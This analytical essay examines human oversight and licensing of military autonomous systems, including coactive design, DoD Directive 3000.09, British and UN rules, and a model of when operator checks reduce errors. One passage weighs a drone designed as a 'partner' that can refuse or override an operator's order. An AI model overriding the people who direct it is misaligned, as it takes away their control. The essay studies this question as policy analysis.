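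The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and considered the levels counterproductive. It attributed most of the problem to popular versions of Sheridan's early work, which planners had treated as a series of stages for developers to advance through, although Sheridan had meant to describe how a person and a machine interact at a given moment.

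One objection is that a single number can't describe a machine that is at several levels at once. While the drone searches for the launcher, it may hold its altitude without human help, offer the operator three possible routes and wait for permission to send a report. The division of work also changes during a mission. The drone might take off automatically, search with the operator's help and fly home by itself if it loses contact.

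The Defense Science Board's larger complaint was that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer rather than its collaboration with the operator. A programme can reach "level 8" by adding functions to the drone, even if the operator can no longer tell what the drone is doing. According to the Board, this produces brittle systems that need extra staff to cover the gaps. It also linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including friendly-fire deaths.

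The Board proposed examining each design from three angles instead of assigning it a level. The first is who benefits at each rank. Software that helps the drone's operator may create more coordination work for the section leader or the mission commander. The second is how the division of work changes over the mission. The third is what the design gives up for its benefits. For example, a route planner tuned to expected conditions may find better routes on an ordinary day but handle surprises worse. Software that commits early to one plan saves computing time but may have difficulty revising the plan when the launcher moves.

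This criticism of using one number as a development target is persuasive, but it is less clear that the levels themselves caused the brittle designs. The Board drew on reviewed studies and field experience, and did not compare programmes that used levels with those that did not. Its report also describes systems that the armed forces rushed into combat without time to work out procedures or training, which could explain many of the same problems.

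The four-function model, which Sheridan helped develop, answers part of the objection by giving each function its own level of automation. It does not describe what information the operator and machine need to exchange. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) argues that levels of autonomy are insufficient for designing complex teams, largely because they neglect how team members depend on one another.

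Licensing by teaming mode can withstand these criticisms if each mode is defined in writing as a division of work between humans and machines for each function in each phase. A licence for "level 6 operation" would not specify that division, so the licensing body would not know what it had approved.

### Coactive design: from steps to requirements

Coactive design is a method for recording that division of work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity alone. A robot that lacks one of these depends on somebody else. This interdependence is "hard" if the job cannot be done without help, and "soft" if help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable. For example, a colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is managing a soft interdependence.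 Johnson and colleagues suspect that managing soft interdependence is often what distinguishes great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

The designers first break the task into steps and list the capacities each step needs. They then name a possible performer for each step and rate that performer on a four-colour scale. Green means the performer can do the step, yellow means it can but not with perfect reliability, orange means it can contribute but not enough to do the step, and red means it cannot do the step.

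The designers also rate how the other team members could support the performer, using the colours with different meanings. Red means no useful help, orange means help the performer needs, yellow means help that improves reliability, and green means help that improves efficiency. The designers then repeat the ratings with another team member as the performer, since there may be several workable ways to divide the task.

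Once the designers have chosen which kinds of help to support, they derive three sorts of requirement:

- Observability means that each party can perceive and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status, and of the task and surroundings.
- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence the other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

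The aim is to have enough of each rather than as much as possible, because an operator who receives every number in the drone's memory will probably miss the important one.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, such as a patch of tall grass. A person could help it decide, but only if the person could see the obstacle (observability), the answer changed the robot's behaviour (directability), and the robot asked before continuing (predictability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question.

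Fong's robot decided for itself if no answer came in time, which may be sensible for a robot in a field. In the strike-support task, the same rule would turn the operator's approval into a veto, because silence would no longer block the report. Testers should therefore include trials in which the operator never answers.

The table below applies the method to four steps of the search for the launcher. The ratings and thresholds are invented.

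| Step | Performer | Supporter | Requirement a licence could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the flight path in wind | Drone: able (green) | Operator: no useful help, because the video arrives late (red) | The drone stays within 10 metres of its path with the radio switched off |
| Recognise the launcher | Drone: not fully reliable (yellow) | Operator: can improve reliability (yellow) | The drone asks about at least 95% of the vehicles it would have mislabelled, and sends no report before an answer |
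| Fix the launcher's position | Drone: unreliable under jamming (yellow) | Operator: can compare landmarks with a map (yellow) | Operators detect and correct 50-metre errors in at least 95% of trials |
| Check for civilians nearby | Operator: may miss someone (yellow) | Drone: can point out movement (yellow) | Operators miss fewer people with the drone's alerts than without them |

The case in the first row requires no communication. The operator cannot help, so the drone must be good enough alone and should be tested without the operator.

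In the second row, the operator needs a picture sharp enough to judge from, and the operator's answer must replace the drone's label. Predictability is harder to achieve, because a detector that assigns high confidence to a wrong label will not query the operator. The test therefore has to include vehicles that the detector mislabels with high confidence. Testers also need to measure how often operators answer correctly, since querying them adds nothing if they recognise launchers from that picture no better than the drone does.

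For the third row, the drone could mark its estimate of the launcher's position on the live video. If the estimate drifts, the operator can see that the marker is off the launcher (observability) and drag it back (directability).

In the fourth row, the drone supports the operator instead. This help is soft because the operator could do the check without it, so the test compares the same task with the alerts on and off. If operators miss just as many people with the alerts on, the alerts should get no credit in the licence.

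Accepting help also creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who gets help navigating but now has to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a drone that relies on an operator to recognise launchers needs a working radio at that moment. The second and third rows therefore require more tests with a weak radio link, unlike the first. The ratings are also only as accurate as the designers' knowledge. An update to the detector could change a yellow rating to green, or the reverse, and the requirements would then have to change too.

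### Does the best team lie between the extremes?

Tate and colleagues concluded from coactive design that the most effective relationship will in general have "neither the least machine autonomy nor the most autonomy". They did not cite a test of this conclusion.

The main support comes from a 2013 competition in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams remotely operate a simulated humanoid robot in a virtual disaster area. The robot had three tasks: crossing mud, hills and debris; driving a car; and attaching a hose to a tap and turning on the water. Each team attempted each task five times. The organisers delayed communications by at least half a second and limited bandwidth, partly to encourage autonomous solutions.

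Twenty-six teams qualified. Johnson's team, which used coactive design and chose to rely on its operator where the operator was better, came first with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39. It scored 95 on the measure of bandwidth saved, while the other eight teams in the final table ranged from 76 to 99, so its bandwidth use was not unusually high.

For the hose task, the team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each movement, but one bad movement still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

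During the five hose runs in the competition, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, and the operator recovered from all eight. The operator used a virtual arm, which calculated the joint angles automatically, for 99% of arm commands. But according to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five runs if the operator couldn't also control joints directly.

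That is decent evidence that a script the operator could correct worked better than a rigid one, but much weaker evidence that coactive design was why the team won the competition. The winners may have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm, and the other teams had human operators as well. The winners also wrote the account of their method. The robot was simulated, and no enemy was jamming it or trying to deceive its operator.

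Other steps are best left entirely to the software or entirely to the operator. Johnson's team left the robot's footsteps to the software because an operator half a second behind could do little to keep the robot balanced. The team left recognising the hose to the operator and wrote no software for it. The overall design was intermediate because it combined steps like these.

This makes the claim by Tate and colleagues less surprising than it sounds. If one step of a long task suits the machine and another suits the person, the best division of the whole task will almost inevitably lie somewhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A licensing body can learn little from this about any particular step, and cannot conclude that adding an approval button makes a fully automatic function safer. Any gain in performance also has to justify the extra testing that intermediate modes need.

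### Teammate or supervised tool

Johnson and colleagues wanted robots to work less like tools and more like teammates. The best argument for this is that the user of a tool has to know what to ask it. Suppose the operator has reported the launcher's position and turned to another screen, and three people then walk out of the trees towards the launcher. A drone that only answers commands would keep filming, but one designed as a teammate would interrupt soon enough that the operator could withdraw the report.

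People and machines can also help each other. Johnson and colleagues model the person and the robot symmetrically, so that either can supply information, judgement or action to the other. Tate and colleagues go further in their companion volume, describing future systems as "full partners" and asking designers to work out when the automation should override the human.

The case for treating the machine as a tool starts from how much human teamwork depends on reading other people. In Schraagen's example, a driver with the right of way waits after seeing a cyclist approach fast and avoid eye contact. If the cyclist looks up and slows down, the driver may go ahead or wave the cyclist through. Soldiers coordinate in similar ways, and an operator who thinks of the drone as a colleague may expect it to notice things it cannot detect. Even Tate and colleagues hesitate over the comparison with human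 teams, because it would imply "a high degree of machine sentience".

Schraagen argues that machines have only "bounded autonomy", an idea he borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that human rationality is always limited. People activate the machine and set the parameters within which it works, and Schraagen thinks these bounds make meaningful human control possible. He wants people to keep ultimate control. The Defense Science Board took a similar view of supervision, writing that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". People also bear responsibility, since a court martial can try an operator or a commander but not a drone.

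Bounds are a weaker safeguard for an adaptive machine. The operator may know that the drone will stay inside a certain valley and look only for launchers, but not know how last week's update changed what it labels a launcher. Even a machine with fixed rules can stay within its limits and hit the wrong target, as the naval guns show. Operators can still treat a complex machine as a tool. An autofocus camera is highly automated, and that automation gives the photographer more control over the picture.

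Supervision and teaming conflict less than the terms suggest. The Board insisted on supervision and also wanted designers to think about a joint human-machine system. Designers can avoid much of the conflict by deciding who has authority separately from how the operator and machine communicate. A drone can send unprompted warnings, flag uncertainty and request information while the operator keeps the final say over every report. This seems the better starting point for strike support, where a mistaken report may be impossible to undo. It would not suit every function. For example, an operator with delayed video should probably not be able to override the software that keeps the drone level.

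The design depends on whether the machine is meant to be a teammate or a tool. A teammate needs some estimate of what the operator knows or is attending to, or it will interrupt at bad moments. Making that estimate requires more sensors and more software to license. A tool needs clear controls and an operator who has time to use them. It is hard to show which approach produces the better team because the Department of Defense's teaming measures are still immature.

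The biggest practical difference between designing a drone as a partner and designing it as a tool is whether it can refuse an order. Suppose the operator orders the drone below the treetops for a closer look at the launcher, and the collision software calculates that it will hit a branch. A partner might refuse, while a tool would warn the operator and then obey. Testers could give both versions the same set of orders, some dangerous and some that the software wrongly flags as dangerous, and count the crashes and missed launchers for each.

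## What current rules require of human judgment, and who approves a system

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the department's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps it unchanged. US policy does not specify whether a weapon's operator should approve each attack, watch with the power to stop it, or only set limits beforehand.

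The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone, even if the drone's position report leads to an artillery strike two minutes later. A lawyer might argue that the drone and the artillery battery together form a weapon system. To set that argument aside, suppose the army fits the drone with a small warhead so that it can dive onto the rocket launcher.

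### What the directive asks of designers, trainers and commanders

Designers must ensure the weapon completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing. For the armed drone, that could mean a two-hour limit and a boundary around the forest road. The controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the weapon's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements resemble coactive design's requirements for observability and directability, but the directive sets no thresholds for them.

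The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including under enemy interference. Commanders must use the weapon in ways that match its design, testing, training and approval, so they may not switch a drone into an unapproved attack mode, even when time is short.

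Requiring human judgment over the use of force is less strict than requiring human control over the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. On this reading, a commander who decides when, where and why to launch the drone can exercise enough judgment even if they cannot steer it afterwards.

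The directive's glossary has 17 entries, including "failure" and "operator", but none for appropriate human judgment. It does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per operator, or list what an operator must know about a target. One version of the drone might show its operator a picture of the launcher and wait for approval. Another might search five kilometres of road for two hours and attack whatever it classifies as a launcher. Both makers could claim that their version allows appropriate judgment, and no one could tell from the directive alone which was wrong.

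Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up this ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the revised text again left the phrase unexplained. The flexible standard does have an advantage, because a rule that a person must approve every shot would outlaw the automatic guns that defend ships, which have to fire within seconds. But a standard can vary between weapons and still be specific for each one. The reviewers could write down what judgment means for this drone, for example that the operator sees the target for at least ten seconds and can cancel until the final dive. Before fielding, they must verify that the controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment, but the directive sets no passing score for that demonstration.

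### Which weapons need senior approval

Whether the drone needs senior approval depends mainly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

A drone is semi-autonomous if the operator marks one launcher on the video and the drone homes in on it. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any launcher of that type along the road, even if the operator can cancel the attack. The boundary is less clear for missiles that lock on after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets, so the classification depends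 partly on how well its users aim it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the department's definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from the legal, testing, AI and acquisition offices and the Joint Staff advises the reviewers. At the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the legal review is complete, testing was realistic, and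 engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment during sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
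- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The department added the third exemption in 2023. It is worded more broadly than the second because it does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. An armed drone guarding a convoy of driverless lorries could therefore select and destroy enemy vehicles without senior review, as long as an operator supervised it. The department may not have intended the exemption to be this broad.

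In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate duties to test the weapon and examine its legality remain.

### How an approval differs from a licence

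An approval under the directive already does some of what Tate and colleagues wanted from a licence. The table compares the two.

| Feature | Approval under the directive | What a licence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons belonging to the Department of Defense | Named teaming modes and operator qualifications; unarmed drones that support strikes |
| Conditions | The algorithms, missions, environments, targets and enemy countermeasures that the reviewers considered | Measured limits, such as wind speed or the operator's time to respond |
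| Expiry | None, although a substantial change requires a new review | A renewal date, even if nobody has reported a change |
| Independence | Three senior officials of the department that buys and uses the weapon | An examiner with no stake in fielding it |
| Publicity | No duty to publish approvals, limits or waivers | A public summary of what the licence covers and the kinds of evidence behind it |

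The conditions come closest to an operating envelope. Using the approved drone in cities rather than forests could trigger a new review, but only if the new use differs "substantially" from the old one, and the directive gives no measure of that. An operator who gradually stops checking the video would not trigger a review, because none of the criteria concerns the operator's performance.

The directive's limited scope is a bigger gap. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or cover law enforcement and border control. The same aircraft could therefore need two senior approvals in one agency but not in another.

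Expiry dates on approvals would not be new to the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones that provides for conditional and time-limited approvals, though mainly to get equipment into use sooner.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published wind limit would tell an enemy which days are safe from the weapon. Congress has dealt with this by requiring the department to report approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons to the congressional defence committees, so some people outside the department can examine the decisions. These reports do little for the soldiers who work beside the weapon, or for allies who must decide whether to let it fly over their territory.

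### Independence and capacity

The three reviewers know the weapon's purpose and can demand information, but they belong to the organisation that wants to use the weapon. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is best placed to challenge them. By law, its director is separate from the officials who buy weapons, and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, and evaluates whether weapons have met them. It also has a seat on the working group, but no vote in the senior review.

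In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to about half that number: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He described the functions he was cutting as redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own test organisations, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing, but it leaves fewer people outside the services who can read a test plan for the armed drone and ask, for instance, why every trial took place in daylight. It is hard to know how much this has weakened tests, partly because the evidence would have to come from the office that lost the staff.

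Hegseth's next reorganisation could bring testers closer to users. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He wants it to have "service-like authorities" and to bring procurement together with operations (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, but Hegseth ordered a small Pentagon office to prepare a path to the command by October 2027, and some of the powers he described may need legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

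Congress was considering a similar idea. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority. In the autumn of 2026, only the Senate's version included the provision, and it was undecided whether the final act would.

There are good reasons to put testers near users, because operators who fly a drone every week will notice problems that a visiting evaluator misses, and fast feedback has helped Ukraine's forces adapt. But a command that pays for the drone, needs it for an operation next month and grades its tests has a strong reason to grade generously. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise. The Ministry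 of Defence then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the ministry but outside the commands that fly its aircraft. A similar separation would let an autonomous warfare command run most of its own tests while someone outside the command decided whether they were enough.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year after that. The latest public version is still the one from January 2023. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Either way, no public evidence shows whether the revision keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment.

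The memorandum hints at the new version's likely direction. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It also asks for systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator who saw the armed drone hit the wrong lorry and then grounded the other drones might satisfy that definition, although the correction would come too late for the people in the lorry. The memorandum does not forbid a stricter rule for weapons, so the department could keep the old standard alongside the new requirements.

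The Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm.

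A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. But the reply is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review and exempts some from that review. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic Phalanx gun, unless "AI" here excludes older, rule-based automation. An official can change a description of practice without changing any rule, so a licensing body could not treat the statement as a condition on the armed drone.

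### Britain's rules and the United Nations draft

Britain's main policy for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software unconnected to weapons, and requires more scrutiny where the risk is higher. It would therefore cover the unarmed reconnaissance drone, with its learned obstacle detector. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, which gives outsiders someone to hold to account. The policy covers the human-machine team as well as the software, but it creates no outside licensing body and does not set a single numerical standard for supervision.

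For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement". Under its 2022 policy on defence AI, this can mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The second option brings the British position close to the American one. An operator who carefully chose the forest road, the time limit and the type of launcher could satisfy either country's policy even after losing contact with the drone.

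Governments at the United Nations talks have also disagreed about whether choices made before launch are enough. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair had asked governments whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

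The clause's position in the draft mattered too. The chair moved it from a part about existing law to one about duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes. By August 2026 the requirement was in paragraph 36, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) praised its specific measures as practical guidance. The draft also prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

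Late in the talks, negotiators changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The new wording could leave a reader unsure who or what exercises the control, because "human" no longer plainly applies to both nouns. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the surrounding text made clear that people exercise the control.

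In another respect, the draft is stricter than the US directive. The chair explained in another United Nations transcript that the draft characterises autonomous weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended, while the US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. If the armed drone's software could choose launchers by itself but the army planned to use it only against launchers that an operator had marked, the drone could avoid senior review under the directive and still count as an autonomous weapon under the draft. The two texts agree closely on target groups, since the chair also distinguished a particular formation chosen by people from a class of targets within which the machine chooses.

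According to the United Nations, the group's chair later told governments that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. But Turkey joined on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. If other governments share that reading, the text requires little more of them than existing law does.

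In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the group two more years. The new mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument but does not commit them to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, so a binding protocol remains possible. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote but cannot make them binding on its members. For now, the armed drone's makers would have to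 look to national rules and the existing law of war.

### The argument from speed

The revised targeting doctrine relies on an argument that also appears often in defence planning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some attacks develop faster than a person can understand them and respond.
2. A force that waits for human approval in those cases will lose to one that does not.
3. Armed forces should not accept a rule that makes them lose.
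4. They should therefore stop requiring human approval where speed decides the outcome.

The first premise is true of missile defence. If a ship's radar first detects a missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds before impact. If four missiles arrive together, someone who had to approve each shot would have about five seconds per missile, minus the time the gun needs to aim. Few people object to automating that decision, particularly when the targets are missiles and not people.

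Operators have more time with most targets. Suppose a rocket launcher needs three minutes to pack up and leave, a drone needs 100 seconds to find and reach it, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check the picture. Even with the check, the attack takes 115 seconds and succeeds. If the launcher could leave after 110 seconds, the same check would let it escape. These numbers are invented, but testers could measure the real ones, along with how many wrong attacks the check prevents. The time available differs so much between weapons that the phrase "speed of warfare" cannot replace those measurements.

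The prospect of drone swarms is a reason to develop and test a faster mode, but not yet to license it for every mission. If both sides send swarms, attack may become as fast as missile defence, and an army cannot redesign its weapons after the war has started. Someone defending the second premise might therefore argue that the launcher example is out of date. But a fast machine can also lead to a quick defeat, for example by using up its warheads on decoys that an operator would have recognised.

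The premises of the argument from speed are stronger than the inference drawn from them. Even where nobody can approve each shot, people can still choose the area, the time, the type of target and the conditions for shutting the weapon off. The directive's second exemption works this way and limits the exempt weapons to defence against equipment. The argument supports exemptions of that kind, including new ones where the timings justify them, but it doesn't support removing human approval from an attack on a parked launcher because other attacks are fast.

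Radio jamming is a better argument for autonomy in many of those slower cases. If a drone has lost contact, an operator cannot approve its attack, however much time there is. The question is then whether the target justifies an attack that nobody can stop, and a faster operator would not help answer that question.

### The argument from responsibility

The opposite argument starts from what happens when an attack kills the wrong people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (no connection with the testing study by Sparrow, Tate and colleagues) gave an influential version in *Killer Robots* in 2007, and a strong form of it can be laid out like this:

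1. When an attack wrongly kills someone, a person must be fairly answerable for it.
2. People are fairly answerable only for what they could understand and prevent.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, nobody may be in a position to understand and prevent that particular attack.
4. Armed forces should therefore use such weapons only if a person understands each attack and can prevent it.

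One objection to the first premise is that victims would rather be alive than have someone to blame. If an autonomous drone killed half as many civilians as a crewed aircraft on the same missions, insisting on having someone to blame would lead to more deaths. Supporters can reply that responsibility also prevents deaths, because a commander who expects to answer for an attack has a reason to examine it more carefully beforehand. This reply is plausible, but it depends on how commanders behave, and it would be weaker if the drone's advantage were large and well tested.

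The second premise seems too strict. An artillery commander cannot stop a shell in flight but is still responsible for where it lands, and officers answer for decisions their subordinates made. The usual reply is that shells are predictable and subordinates are themselves responsible. The International Committee of the Red Cross made the point about predictability in November 2026, when it contrasted unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet's distinct trajectory, the Los Angeles Times reports. A drone that sometimes mistakes a lorry for a launcher fits neither comparison well, because nobody can foresee the individual mistake and the drone cannot be tried in court.

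But a commander could know before launch that the drone makes this mistake once in 200 attacks on roads with civilian traffic, and hardly ever on closed military roads. The commander would then know the risk of sending it down a busy road and could fairly answer for that decision. This requires the commander to understand the weapon's record within its operating envelope, rather than each attack. It works only if the record is good and still describes the current version, which is a problem for an adaptive drone.

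The argument gives armed forces a reason not to launch a weapon whose errors nobody has measured, and to keep a way of stopping a weapon after launch where practical. It does not establish that a person must approve each attack. It also creates a problem for its supporters, because armed forces can meet a rule requiring a responsible person for every attack by assigning someone just to hold that responsibility.

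### When the operator gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described that danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they made them after abruptly having to take over from the automation in a confusing situation.

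The fatal Uber accident of 2018 follows the same pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some of the blame. They also found that the company had switched off the car's own emergency braking during automated driving and did too little to check whether its drivers stayed attentive. This left a single tired or bored person as the main safeguard for software still being tested.

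Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how officials should supervise government algorithms and argues more generally, from earlier research, that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies expect. The policies may even make matters worse by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and by shifting responsibility from the agency that chose it to the front-line worker nominally in charge. Green's evidence comes mainly from civilian decisions, such as those of judges who see risk scores. Soldiers have different training and much less time, so his findings are a reason to worry about similar problems in military systems but don't show how well soldiers supervise them.

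Operators are sometimes to blame for a failure, as when one leaves the controls during an attack, and blaming the system every time would give them less reason to pay attention. A fair test is whether an attentive, properly trained person in the same position could have prevented the outcome. If such people cancel a drone's mistaken dive in 98 of 100 realistic trials, an operator who fails to cancel one should have to explain why. If they cancel it in only 40, it is more important to ask why anyone approved the drone with that operator as its safeguard.

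Green would require an agency to prove that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review. Under this rule, the officials who approve an armed drone would have to show how often operators catch its mistakes, and sign their names to the result. Directive 3000.09 already identifies these officials and requires them to verify that operators can exercise judgment, but it doesn't require them to publish the evidence. After a wrongful strike, the operator's few seconds at the screen may therefore be far easier to examine than the officials' decision to approve the drone.

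## When a human check reduces errors and when it adds them

Officials who approve an armed drone need to know how often its operator catches the drone's mistakes and how often the operator overturns its correct decisions. Overturning a correct decision adds an error that would not have occurred without the human check.

Suppose the drone's software examines each vehicle on the forest road and recommends attacking it or leaving it alone. One operator reviews each recommendation and accepts or reverses it. Because there are only two options, each reversal either corrects an error or creates one.

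### The team's error rate

Let $p$ be the chance that the machine is wrong, $c$ the chance that the operator corrects a wrong recommendation, and $f$ the chance that the operator overturns a right one. The team ends up wrong if the machine is wrong and the operator misses it, which has probability $p(1-c)$. It also ends up wrong if the machine is right and the operator overturns it, which has probability $(1-p)f$. These cannot both happen to the same recommendation, so the team's error rate is their sum:

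$$E = p(1-c) + (1-p)f$$

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and 950 are right. An operator who corrects 60% of the wrong ones ($c$ = 60%) and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones ($f$ = 2%) removes 30 errors and adds 19. That leaves 39 errors, a rate of 3.9%. If the same operator corrected only 30% of the wrong recommendations, there would be 35 old errors and 19 new ones. The error rate would then be 5.4%, higher than the machine's 5% without the operator.

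The check reduces errors only if the operator corrects more recommendations than they spoil, which means that

$$c > \frac{(1-p)f}{p}$$

For this machine and this value of $f$, the break-even point is $c$ = 38%.

A more accurate machine is harder for an operator to improve on. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, while an operator with $f$ = 2% changes about 20 right recommendations to wrong ones. Even if the operator caught all 10 errors, the team would make twice as many mistakes as the machine alone. An operator who catches every error reduces the total only if $f$ is below about 1%, and one who catches 60% of errors would need an $f$ below about 0.6%.

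| Machine wrong ($p$) | Right ones overturned ($f$) | Wrong ones corrected ($c$) | Errors per 1,000, machine alone | Errors per 1,000, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 60% | 50 | 39 |
| 5% | 2% | 38% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 2% | 30% | 50 | 54 |
| 1% | 2% | 60% | 10 | 24 |
| 1% | 2% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 60% | 10 | 9 |

### When one kind of mistake is worse than the other

A total error count gives an attack on a family's lorry the same weight as a launcher that gets away. Suppose the operator can cancel attacks but not order them, and 10 of 1,000 recommended attacks are wrong. With $c$ = 60% and $f$ = 2%, the operator cancels 6 of the 10 wrongful attacks and about 20 attacks on real launchers. Total errors rise from 10 to about 24, but wrongful attacks fall from 10 to 4.

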